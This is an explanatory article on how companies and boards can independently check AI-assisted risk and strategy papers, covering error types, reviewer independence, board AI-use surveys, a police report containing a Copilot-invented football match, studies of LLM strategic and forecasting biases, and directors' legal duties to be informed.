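# Independent verification of AI-assisted risk and strategy analysis in corporate governance

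## What is verified, who verifies it and when

Independent verification of AI-assisted analysis means checking a risk assessment or strategy paper that an AI system helped to produce, before a company acts on it. The system may have found a source, summarised a contract, calculated a valuation, drafted the text or recommended a course of action. The decision-maker is whoever acts on the result, usually a board of directors, one of its committees or a senior executive.

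Such checks are needed because of how boards get their information. *Using AI in the Boardroom*, by DeNicola, Berlin and Smilowitz, three advisers at the accounting firm PwC, points out that directors receive nearly all of it from the managers they supervise, and that management teams already use AI to prepare board materials. Directors may therefore rely on a paper that managers relied on AI to prepare, even though neither group has opened the underlying documents.

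### From question to decision

The following example is invented to illustrate the steps, and its numbers do not indicate real error rates. Suppose a manufacturer is considering buying one of its suppliers, and its strategy team uses an AI system to draft the paper for the board. The finished paper contains 200 checkable claims, meaning statements that someone could show to be right or wrong. Ten are false. Nine of these would embarrass the team but not change the board's decision, such as a rival's market share that is two points too high or a warehouse listed in the wrong town. The tenth, which is decisive, is that the supplier's largest customer, the source of a third of its revenue, has a contract until 2031 and cannot leave early. The contract actually lets the customer leave if the supplier changes hands.

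The paper begins when the chief executive asks the strategy team whether to buy the supplier and at what price. The team may already ask an AI system at this stage to suggest what to look into. The Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025), the British government's guidance on the quality of analysis, puts agreement on scope before any analytical work. Before drafting starts, a company can likewise list what the paper must cover, such as customer contracts, pension debts, lawsuits and the option of not buying. The list takes about an hour to write, and reviewers can later check the finished paper against it.

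In the next stage, research, the AI system may search the web, read the data room (the seller's collection of contracts and accounts) and return summaries. A checker at this stage can compare the summaries with the documents. In the example, the false claim about the customer contract first appears here, and anyone who reads the termination clause will find the error. It is harder to find later, because the claim is copied from document to document without the clause.

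The team, or the AI system, calculates a valuation from the research. A checker can rerun the calculation or, better, build a second version without looking at the first. Neither check will expose the contract problem, because the arithmetic can be correct even when the valuation is based on a third of the revenue continuing until 2031.

During drafting, an AI system turns notes and numbers into prose and may add a recommendation. The useful check at this stage is to trace each sentence to a note or number and question any sentence that has none. In the management review that follows, finance, legal and risk staff read the draft and an executive sponsor approves it. Most formal controls fit between the finished draft and its dispatch to the board, including review by a second AI model, review by people, and a red team that looks for ways the plan could be wrong. This period is often short,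 and the sponsor may badly want the deal.

Finally, the directors read the materials, ask questions and decide, and AI can be used a second time at this stage. DeNicola and colleagues write that directors can use it to summarise board packages and draft questions for management, among other things. A director may then vote based on a summary that nobody in management has seen, and that summary may omit a caveat that was kept through every earlier check. DeNicola and colleagues warn that a summary is no substitute for reading the materials. They also advise boards to decide in advance what to do when a director's AI output disagrees with management's figures.

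Board papers rarely move through these stages in order. If the seller raises the price the night before the meeting, the valuation must be redone, and the earlier check does not cover the new version. *The AQuA Book* therefore recommends quality assurance at every stage, with repeated reviews where the work changes.

### Four things that can be wrong

A paper can contain a false fact, a wrong calculation or a bad inference, or it can leave something out. Each of these problems takes a different check to find, so a company that has checked a paper may have looked for only one of them.

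A checker needs a source outside the paper to find a false fact. Comparing the claim about the 2031 contract with the contract itself will expose the error. Careful reading will not, and neither will a second AI model that sees only the draft, because the claim is well written, plausible and consistent with everything around it.

A calculation can be wrong even when all its inputs are correct. For example, someone may convert euros to dollars twice, or add a subsidiary's debt to a total that already includes it. Checking the inputs against their sources does not reveal such a mistake, but recalculating the result does. Recalculation does not reveal false inputs, because it uses the same ones.

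An inference is the step from facts and figures to a conclusion, such as "The supplier's sales grew by 8 percent a year for three years, so they will grow by 8 percent a year for the next five." The fact and the calculation behind it may both be correct, and no document refutes the inference. Finding the weakness takes someone who knows the business or whose job is to argue the other side, and competent reviewers may still disagree about whether it is a weakness.

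Omissions are the hardest errors to check for. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the rules for AI in New York's courts, separates errors of commission, which are present in the output, from errors of omission, which are not. A checker can compare a misquoted judgment with the record, but nothing in the output points to a judgment that the AI system missed. Williams concludes that the only way to find the missing judgment is to redo the work.

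That conclusion is a little too strong for board papers. A director who happens to know that the supplier has an underfunded pension scheme will notice that the paper never mentions pensions, and so will a reviewer with the list of required topics. But both bring knowledge from outside the paper, so Williams is still right on the central point that reviewing the text, however carefully, will not reveal what is missing from it.

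### What makes a check worth having

Verification means checking, before a decision, whether a paper's claims and reasoning are correct. *The AQuA Book* uses the word more narrowly, for checks that an analysis is free of error and meets its specification, and uses "validation" for checks that it suits its purpose. An error-free valuation that met its specification would pass verification in this narrower sense, but it would fail validation if it covered the wrong division. A board needs both checks, so the wider meaning is more useful here.

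A check's detection rate is the share of existing errors that it finds. A reviewer who finds eight of the ten false claims in the acquisition paper has a detection rate of 80 percent. Nobody knows how many errors a real paper contains, so a company that wants to measure the rate has to plant known errors, called seeded errors, and count how many the reviewers find. According to *The AQuA Book*, Britain's energy department trains analysts in a similar way, by having them practise on a deliberately sabotaged model.

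The detection rate alone can make a check look better than it is. A reviewer who queried all 200 claims would score 100 percent without helping anyone tell the true claims from the false ones. Williams therefore pairs the rate at which people catch incorrect output with the rate at which they accept correct output. If the reviewer who finds eight errors also queries a tenth of the 190 true claims, the strategy team receives 27 queries, 19 of them about true claims.

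Some errors also matter more than others. A material claim is one that would change the decision if it were false, like the claim about the customer contract. A director who picks 20 of the 200 claims at random and checks them perfectly has about a two in three chance of finding at least one false claim, but only a one in ten chance of finding the decisive one. Sorting the claims by consequence first improves those odds a great deal, but only if the person sorting them recognises that a routine line about a contract's end date concerns a third of the revenue.

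Independence is the degree to which a checker's errors are unrelated to those of the person or system that produced the analysis. In everyday use, the word means that the checker is a separate person with no stake in the result. *The AQuA Book* requires the analyst and the person who formally assures the analysis to be different people, even for quick and simple work. But separate people can still make the same mistake. If a colleague in another department checks the contract claim by giving the same AI system the same question and summary, they will probably get the same wrong answer.

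Suppose two reviewers each miss two of the ten false claims. If their misses are unrelated, an average of two false claims in every five such papers will get past both reviewers. If they always miss the same two, both claims get through every time and the second reviewer adds nothing. Checkers' errors are correlated when they coincide more often than chance would produce, and the number of checkers is then a poor guide to the safety of the paper.

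People who check a machine's output are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept that output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms that researchers have seen in aviation and monitoring tasks: people overlook problems that the automated system fails to flag, and they follow its advice when it is wrong. In the acquisition example, a lawyer would show the first form by never asking about change-of-ownership clauses because the AI summary raised no concern, and the second by seeing the clause and still deferring to the summary. Experiments on human reviewers have measured how strong the effect is.

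### Who does the checking

Many companies describe the division of labour with the Three Lines Model of the international Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026) include a revised version of the model, published on 8 July 2026 and addressed mainly to boards. Managers form the first line. They own the risks and run the processes, so this line includes the strategy team and its executive sponsor. The second line consists of specialists, such as a risk function, who support, monitor and challenge the managers. Internal audit is the third line and gives independent assurance, meaning an objective assessment of whether governance, risk management and controls work. It reports functionally to the board, which helps it raise problems without undue influence, and it takes no management decisions (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the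 Three Lines Model*).

The boundary of the second line is disputed. Marks argues in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* that the new definition is so broad that it covers much of the company, and that a finance department clearly has duties in both the first and second lines. In an acquisition, for example, finance may build the valuation one week and question it the next. Classifying finance as second line does not make the errors in its review independent of the errors in the valuation.

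The lines also leave a gap in the checking of individual board papers. Internal audit assesses processes, so it can examine whether the company checks its board papers properly, perhaps by reviewing a sample from last year. But its role, as the IIA defines it, does not oblige an auditor to read a particular acquisition paper before the board meets. Unless the company assigns that check to a named person, it falls to the people who wrote the paper and whichever specialists they choose to ask.

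*The AQuA Book* closes this gap with four roles for each piece of analysis. A commissioner asks for the work, and an analyst does it and tests it. An assurer, who must be independent of the analyst, reviews those tests, adds others and reports errors back. An approver scrutinises the work of both. If time runs out, the team has to say so in a statement of what it did and did not assure. In the example, the chief executive would be the commissioner and the strategy team would be the analyst. The assurer would come from outside that team and have enough standing to get the paper changed, a condition some regulators call effective challenge.

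Assigning roles does not by itself guarantee that errors will be caught. Britain's Department for Education, which works under this guidance, made an error in its school funding allocations for 2024–25 that its quality assurance missed. It then ran an internal review to find out why, and commissioned and published an independent review.

### How boards use AI, and under what rules

The most detailed recent figures come from Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026). Deloitte ran the survey in March and April 2026 with the Society for Corporate Governance, an association of company secretaries and other governance professionals. The respondents came from 92 public and 14 private companies, and not all answered every question. The table gives the main results for public companies. Respondents could choose several answers to each question except the first.

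| Question | Responses | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company support AI in board and committee work? | 87 | Not expressly 47%; permitted, without standard tools 25%; company tools available 8%; company tools used by default 6%; other 14% |
| Has the board used AI for meeting-related work in the past six months? | 73 | Unsure 71%; analysing reports and data 10%; other 21%; smaller shares for other tasks |
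| Has it used AI for oversight in the past six months? | 61 | Unsure 72%; risk 8%; scenario analysis 8%; strategy 7%; competitor analysis 7%; other 15%; smaller shares for other tasks |
| Are there rules for directors' use of AI? | 72 | No board-specific rules 51%; security and confidentiality 28%; acceptable use 26%; legal matters and record-keeping 21%; human review, source validation or accuracy checks 8% |

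The striking answer in Deloitte's survey is "unsure". The respondents were mainly corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers, who may not know what a director does with a board paper at home. The Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Deloitte Survey Tracks Corporate Boards’ Use of AI* (2026) wrongly describes them as directors, which would make that answer very odd, and readers can find the error only by checking the original source. The survey asked about boards, so its results cannot show how many papers management drafts with AI, although Deloitte notes that some respondents' comments point to that use.

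Directors themselves report far more use. In a survey of 104 directors of American public companies, reported in Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*, 82 percent had used generative AI for board work in the past six months, up from 66 percent in September 2025. Roughly 30 percent had used it to summarise board materials. In *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom*, an early 2026 survey by the Norwegian business school NHH, 75 percent reported using AI in some form, including 40 percent who used it to read and summarise board materials in advance, 20 percent for risk assessment and 19 percent for strategic scenarios. NHH recruited partly through directors' associations and LinkedIn groups, and AI users may have been more willing to respond, so its figures could be too high, though Deloitte's figures for known use are almost certainly too low.

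The survey results are much more consistent on rules. More than four in five of the Norwegian board members had no formal guidelines from their organisation. Of the American directors, 54 percent said their company had no guidance for them and 6 percent reported a formal policy specific to the board. In Deloitte's survey, eight of the eleven private companies that answered had no board-specific rules. The rules that do exist mostly protect the company's secrets. About six of the 72 public companies (8 percent) expect someone to review AI output, validate its sources or check its accuracy.

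## How errors enter AI-assisted analysis and reach decision-makers

Few companies require anyone to check AI output before directors see it, and companies rarely publish board papers that turn out to be wrong. Consultancies have delivered reports with fabricated citations, but one of the fullest public records of an AI error in a risk assessment comes from a British police force. In October 2025 West Midlands Police advised on whether fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match at Aston Villa, in Birmingham, on 6 November. Its written report cited an earlier match that never took place. An official inspector and a parliamentary committee later examined how the report was produced.

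### An invented match in a police report

The report went to a safety advisory group that Birmingham City Council had convened for the event. Much like a board committee, the group received a risk assessment and a recommendation from specialists and could question them before giving its advice.

The police at first planned to let the away fans in. They changed their position after reading official Dutch reports and talking to Dutch commanders about the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Nobody recorded the video call with the commanders on 1 October, and the officer who took part turned his handwritten notes into an email and then disposed of the notes. As a result, Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said. His letter to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces' contributions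 to safety advisory groups*, gave his preliminary views.

The false match came late in the sequence of events. On 7 October an officer briefed the advisory group orally, and Cooke found nothing materially wrong with the briefing apart from one discrepancy about burning flags. Two days later the group's chair asked the force for a clearer rationale, according to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). The event's senior commander replied on 10 October in a letter containing several inaccurate statements. On 16 October officers gave another oral briefing, which did not repeat those statements, and the group confirmed its advice to cut the away fans' ticket allocation to zero.

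After public criticism, the chair asked the police for a written report on the intelligence behind their assessment. The report, which the force supplied for a meeting on 24 October, contained the false match. The group had confirmed its advice eight days before it discussed the report, but the chair had said that the group would rely on it for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue".

According to the report, Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. The chief constable told Cooke that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. But another interviewee said the claim about the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". Cooke's letter lists eight inaccuracies in the report and attributes only this one to AI.

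| Claim in the report of 24 October | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in Britain against West Ham in 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam | Dutch commanders told inspectors 1,200; the force's own records said about 2,000 |
| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli Defence Forces | The claim merged several sources and wrongly presented the result as fact |
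| 500 to 600 fans intentionally targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions a single assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
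| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The invented match was the easiest of the eight to disprove, since anyone could have looked up West Ham's results. The other seven are harder to catch because most exaggerate or distort something that did happen. For example, the figure of 5,000 officers may have come from an Israeli national team match in Paris, which is the context in which the Dutch commanders told inspectors they had mentioned it. The chief constable later described the figure to the Home Affairs Committee as a "professional assumption".

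All seven errors make the disorder, or the Maccabi fans' part in it, look worse than the evidence supports. Carelessness alone would probably have produced some errors in the fans' favour. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing view, had influenced the content and strength of the assessments. A reviewer who finds several errors in a board paper can check whether they all favour the recommendation.

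### How the report got past the force's controls

West Midlands Police had a dedicated intelligence structure that could have checked the report, but some of the material never passed through it, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. Cooke concluded that the force had therefore not properly validated everything it relied on. The corporate equivalent is a strategy team sending an acquisition paper straight to the board, without review by the company's risk function, because the seller's deadline is close.

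An officer told the inspectors that the force had drawn its main media messages from the report, and Cooke found that the report's unnoticed inaccuracies had led to misleading public statements.

The police also consulted only one foreign force, the Dutch police, although Maccabi had played more recently in other countries. They did not consult representatives of Birmingham's own Jewish community until after they had recommended excluding the fans, though they had consulted regional and national representatives of a Jewish security charity. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that this limited the force's access to information that might have challenged its view of the fans.

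Cooke called the exclusion of away fans "a wholly exceptional decision" and wrote that the recommendation should have been challenged more within the force. He found that the police had argued so emphatically that the advisory group had little choice but to agree. More officers than usual attended the group's meetings, and they were more senior.

The committee's report, published in February 2026, is harsher than Cooke's letter and gives AI a larger role. It agrees with Cooke about confirmation bias and adds that the force "failed to do even basic due diligence" on its information, including false information that AI had generated. Citing confidential evidence, it traces some key claims about the Amsterdam disorder to a Copilot query and says an AI search produced some of the questionable information in the letter of 10 October. That letter reached the chair before the group confirmed its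 advice, so AI output may have influenced the original decision as well as its reconsideration. The committee does not identify which sentences came from AI, and the public cannot inspect the confidential evidence, so the West Ham match remains the only specific error publicly traced to Copilot.

The committee also criticised the advisory group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards. The events in Amsterdam were on public record, so the group could have compared the police account with official Dutch documents. Instead, its request gave the police an opportunity to strengthen their case. A board that approves an acquisition and then asks management for supporting evidence gives management the same incentive to strengthen its case, because there is now a decision to defend.

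The force took months to admit where the false match came from. The chief constable told the committee on 1 December that it resulted from "social media scraping", and on 6 January that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. A letter of 12 January corrected this. Further evidence suggested to the committee that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had initially told the chief constable about it. Directors who ask management whether AI contributed to a paper may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer, unless the company records AI use when the work is done.

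### Strategic advice that follows fashion

Whether a company should compete on price or on a distinctive product cannot be looked up like a football result, and AI can give bad advice on such a question without stating a false fact. To look for this problem, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, presented large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with seven strategic tensions. Each had two options, such as using technology to automate employees' work or to augment it, or favouring long-term or short-term results.

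*Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that researchers ran 15,000 simulations on seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The researchers expected the choices to vary if the models were responding to the details of each situation, but the models usually clustered around the same options. They preferred a distinctive product to a commodity, augmentation to automation and the long term to the short term. The researchers explain this by saying that words such as "augmentation" have favourable associations in the training text and words such as "commoditization" have unfavourable ones.

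In many cases the preference stayed strong even when the researchers reworded the question or asked for an analysis of pros and cons. Detailed descriptions of the company reduced the bias only modestly, according to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, a summary of the study. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both options instead of choosing one. According to the summary, managers should treat such a mixed recommendation as a warning sign and work out the risks and benefits of each option separately.

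The models' answers were not necessarily wrong. Without context, a choice between long-term and short-term results has no correct answer for a particular company, and giving the same answer every time is compatible with good judgement. Suppose, for illustration, that the long-term option is right for 70 percent of companies. An adviser who knows nothing about a client does best to recommend it every time, and will be right 70 percent of the time. An adviser who recommended it to a random 70 percent of clients, and the alternative to the rest, would be right only 58 percent of the time.

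The result with company descriptions is stronger evidence, because details about a company ought to change at least some recommendations, though how many is unknown. The study recorded which options the models chose but did not follow real companies to see which options worked. It therefore shows that the models lean in a particular direction, but not how often that lean produces bad advice.

The wording of a forced choice can create a preference in an AI model. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) studied repeated choices between options with uncertain payoffs and found that models turned small, incidental asymmetries into stable preferences. It also warns that the order of options in a prompt can shape the output. A strategy team can easily check for this effect by asking the question again with the options in reverse order.

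Some business problems have a calculable best answer, which makes it possible to tell a bias from a reasonable preference. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) used one such problem, a standard stock-ordering task, to test GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small Llama model over several rounds for five established human decision biases. In a simple version of the problem, a shop buys newspapers for £1, sells them for £3 and cannot return the leftovers. It earns most on average by ordering enough to meet all demand on two days in three. Liu and colleagues warn that models may reproduce and even amplify human biases, but they found that structured, rule-based prompts effectively limited the models' reliance on rules of thumb. All three models are now old. Rules may also help more in a stock-ordering problem, where someone can write down the right method, than in a choice of strategy.

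Warning a model about a bias may not remove it. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports an experiment in which models were given scientific abstracts and papers that explicitly described a human behaviour as a bias, and still imitated it. The imitation was strongest when the behaviour was closest to what the model already tended to choose. Telling a model in a prompt to avoid management fashions may therefore be less effective than the user hopes.

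If models from several developers lean the same way, a second model will often make the same recommendation as the first without adding evidence. The trendslop researchers still think AI can be useful for generating alternatives and finding blind spots, if managers know which way the models lean. In the hypothetical acquisition from the previous section, the strategy team could ask for the best case for signing a shorter supply contract and buying nothing. Directors would then see an option that the first draft might have dismissed in a sentence.

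### What ChatGPT did to managers' forecasts

Advice matters only if it changes what people decide, so an experiment needs to observe the people as well as the model. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia.

In an experiment described by Çelebi (2025) in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, participants saw a chart of Nvidia's recent price and privately forecast what it would be a month later. The researchers then randomly assigned some to discuss the stock in small groups of colleagues, without AI, and the rest to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone then submitted a revised forecast.

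The two groups started with similar expectations, but those who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts proved less accurate than its original ones, while the discussion group's had improved. The ChatGPT group also became more likely to give prices with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

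Because participants were split randomly, the experiment is good evidence that consulting ChatGPT raised forecasts relative to discussion, but much weaker evidence about accuracy. Everyone forecast the same stock over one month, and the price evidently ended low enough to make cautious forecasts more accurate. If Nvidia had risen sharply, the same upward revisions might have looked wise. ChatGPT also had no live market data. The researchers sensibly recommend combining AI with discussion among people, but neither group did both.

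Broader tests suggest that the optimism was not limited to one stock. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* summarises a January 2026 talk by the finance professor Clifton Green, whose team tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 500 random stocks from the past century, the models forecast an average return of about 2 percent for the next month, while the actual average was 1.12 percent. When ranking stocks, the models gave heavy weight to recent gains and losses, although returns in the data tended to reverse in the short term. They did the same with simulated returns, so memorised prices from the training data cannot explain the result. Explicitly warning the models about this error removed at most a third of the effect.

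The same tendency could lead a model to project a supplier's past sales growth into the future in an acquisition paper, and a manager who wants the deal has little reason to object. AI output can also persuade its reviewers, which makes the optimism harder to remove later.

False facts and weak reasoning can also appear in the same answer. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity on stock recommendations. They found financial misconceptions, mistakes carried from one step to the next, and outdated or invented information in the answers. But they found that the models could outperform the market when people guided and supervised them appropriately.

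### Evidence of good AI judgement

Other studies find AI judgement much better than the Nvidia experiment suggests, especially when researchers combine many answers. *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) used 120 business models, half written by AI and half submitted by competition entrants. Language models compared these in pairs and predicted which was more likely to succeed. The researchers varied the language model, the prompt and the assigned role, such as founder or investor, and compared the resulting rankings with those of human experts.

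Single answers were unreliable. The researchers presented each pair of businesses in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same one both times. *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the study, reports rates from 29.9 percent for GPT-3.5 to 80.9 percent for GPT-4 Turbo, both prompted to reason step by step. Random picks would agree half the time, so a rate of 29.9 percent means that the order of the businesses often decided the answer.

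Combining the answers cancelled much of this inconsistency. The pooled AI evaluations correlated at about 0.67 with those of the human experts, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Increasing the number of evaluations helped more than increasing their variety. A strategy team that asks a chatbot once which of two plans is better uses the method that performed worst, even though the same technology can produce a ranking close to an expert's.

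An AI's analysis can agree with experts and still be wrong, because experts may be poor judges themselves. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested predictions against a real outcome, the amount of money 30 American technology projects raised on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects were still raising money when they were chosen, and all had launched after the models' training data ended. Models read anonymised summaries of about 500 words and compared every pair of projects in both orders, choosing which would raise more. Using the same summaries, 346 managers each compared three pairs, and three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects.

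The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered 79 percent of the pairs correctly, compared with 67 percent for the best investor. The managers' combined ranking was right on 56 percent, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Forced choices can therefore produce accurate judgements, as long as the situation is specific enough for one option to turn out better.

The comparison has limits that matter to a company choosing a tool. With only 30 projects, the difference between Gemini and the best investor narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A company also has to choose its model before it knows the outcome, and the Claude models ranked near the bottom of the AI systems here despite strong results on common benchmarks. Language models may also be well suited to predicting how much money a project will raise from the public, because a preference for popular ideas could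 help with that task even though it is a weakness in a strategy adviser.

AI has improved quickly in forecasting contests, which cover a wider range of questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports on a series of contests between professional forecasters and AI systems on the platform Metaculus. In the second quarter of 2025, the team of bots trailed the professionals by about 20 points per question. By summer 2026, the ten best bots were 0.26 points behind, a statistical tie, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the ten best, finishing about 12 points behind the professionals.

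*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports similar results from other contests. AI systems have probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark, and a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup in August. De Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. Given these results, it would be wrong to cite the Nvidia experiment as proof that AI forecasts badly in late 2026. The experiment's finding that a chatbot can make managers more optimistic and more certain is more likely to still hold.

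Forecasting contest results do not transfer directly to board papers. Contest organisers write precise questions and later learn the answers, whereas a strategy team must decide which questions to ask. Many of its questions are also conditional. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) states that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. An acquisition paper depends on such a forecast, for instance whether a supplier's largest customer will stay if a manufacturer buys the supplier. Even an excellent forecaster will probably get that wrong if the summary it works from wrongly states that the customer cannot leave until 2031.

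## What company law, regulators and standards require

No general rule in American, British, Australian or EU law requires a company to have AI-assisted analysis independently verified before acting on it. The manufacturer in the acquisition example could lawfully send its board a paper that nobody outside the strategy team had read. By contrast, most countries require an outside auditor to examine the annual accounts of every large company. The new AI audit laws apply to the companies that build the models, not to those that use them.

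The rules that come closest to requiring independent verification vary in legal force. Binding law consists of statutes, the judgments that interpret them and, in Australia, the standards of the financial regulator APRA. A company or director who breaks it can be taken to court. Supervisory expectations are weaker. They describe the practices a regulator looks for, usually at banks, and departing from them is not in itself an offence. The main American example is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, and Britain, Canada and Singapore have comparable documents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks, has a newer text to guide its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Voluntary standards bind only companies that adopt them or promise a customer to follow them.

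| Text | Force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware General Corporation Law, section 141(e) | Binding law | In force |
| UK Companies Act 2006, sections 173 and 174 | Binding law | In force |
| Australian Corporations Act 2001, section 189 | Binding law | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 on human oversight | Binding law | Legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to December 2027 for most listed high-risk uses |
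| Australia: APRA standards CPS 220 and CPS 230 | Binding on financial firms | In force |
| United States: Federal Reserve and other agencies, SR 26-2 | Supervisory | Issued April 2026; excludes generative AI |
| United States: OCC framework | Supervisory, for examiners | Issued November 2026 |
| Britain: PRA statement SS1/23 | Supervisory | In effect since May 2024 |
| Canada: OSFI guideline E-23 | Supervisory | Final; takes effect in May 2027 |
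| Singapore: MAS guidelines on AI risk | Supervisory | Published for consultation in November 2025 |
| NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001, COSO framework | Voluntary | Available |
| UK Corporate Governance Code | Comply or explain | New declaration on controls covers financial years from January 2026 |

### Directors' duty to be informed

If the directors approve the acquisition without knowing that the supplier's largest customer can leave, a court will ask what they did to inform themselves, and will not hold them liable merely because the paper was wrong. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors must consider the material information reasonably available to them before they decide. They breach this duty only if they are grossly negligent.

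The best-known breach is *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1985. The directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars, had approved its sale for $55 a share at a meeting of about two hours. They relied mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and saw no study of what the company was worth. The finance chief's calculations tested only whether a buyer could finance the purchase from the company's own cash flow. The directors argued that the law allowed them to rely on their officers. The court replied that the law protects reliance on a report only if the report is pertinent to the decision and deserves good-faith, not blind, reliance. An AI-assisted valuation would fail the same test if it valued the wrong thing.

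Section 141(e), the provision the directors invoked, fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on anyone else, if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the company chose the person with reasonable care. Directors are therefore protected more easily when they rely on a paper from the company's own strategy team than when they rely on one from a consultancy.

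Shareholders can still defeat the defence. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a dispute over a departing Disney president's severance package, the same court listed several ways to do it. A shareholder might show that the directors never actually relied on the expert, that they were to blame for a careless choice of expert, or that the board missed a material, available fact so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert advised. In the acquisition example, the termination clause was available because the seller had put the contract in the data room. It is much less clear that the clause was obvious if the contract was one of several hundred.

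Directors who fail these tests seldom pay damages. Since 1986 Delaware has let a company's charter remove its directors' monetary liability for carelessness, and most large companies' charters do so. Section 141(e) protects only directors, so an executive who used an AI system to write the paper and does not sit on the board cannot rely on it.

British law has no equivalent protection. The Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgement under section 173, and reasonable care, skill and diligence under section 174. Directors are judged under section 174 by both what anyone in their role ought to know and what they themselves know. A former software engineer on the board would therefore have less excuse than a colleague for trusting a chatbot's citations. Directors may take advice and delegate work, but in *Re Barings (No 5)* (1999), which followed the collapse of Barings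 Bank under one trader's hidden losses, the High Court held that they must keep supervising what they delegate and know enough about the business to do so. Section 1157 lets a court excuse a director who acted honestly and reasonably, but the director cannot know whether it will before being sued.

Australia has the most demanding test of the three. Under section 189 of the Corporations Act, a court presumes that a director's reliance on information or advice was reasonable if the director acted in good faith and assessed it independently, taking account of what the director knew about the company and how complex its business was. The information or advice must come from an employee, a professional adviser or expert, another director or officer, or a board committee on which the director did not serve. If it comes from an employee, the director must have reasonable grounds to believe that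 the employee is reliable and competent. Anyone suing the director must then prove that the reliance was unreasonable.

An independent assessment in this sense is the director's own thinking about the advice. The director must do more than read the conclusion but does not need a second team or a search of the data room, so the assessment falls well short of independent verification. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the Australian companies regulator sued the directors of the Centro property group for approving accounts that classified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Managers had prepared the accounts, and the outside auditors had missed the error. The Federal Court held that the directors should have read the accounts carefully enough to notice it, because they knew or should have known about the debts, and that they could not leave this task to others. When the directors complained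 about the volume of their board papers, the judge answered that a board can control the information it receives.

That answer is a problem for a director who reads an AI summary instead of a 400-page pack. On the judge's reasoning, the director should ask management for a shorter pack. But *Healey* concerned annual accounts, which Australian directors must formally approve, and a court might be more lenient about a strategy paper that no statute mentions.

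### Whether AI output can count as advice

These reliance provisions predate chatbots and describe sources of advice as people. How they apply depends largely on who used the AI system.

If a manager uses an AI system to draft an acquisition paper and then signs the paper, the directors are relying on the manager, and section 141(e) or section 189 can apply just as if the manager had used a spreadsheet. But the statutes allow directors to rely on employees because employees are supposed to bring some competence to what they report, and a manager who forwards a chatbot's answer unread has brought none. Directors who did not know this may still have relied in good faith, but good faith would be harder to show if they knew, or if they noticed signs of it and chose not to ask. If the company records AI use, directors will find it harder to claim they did not know.

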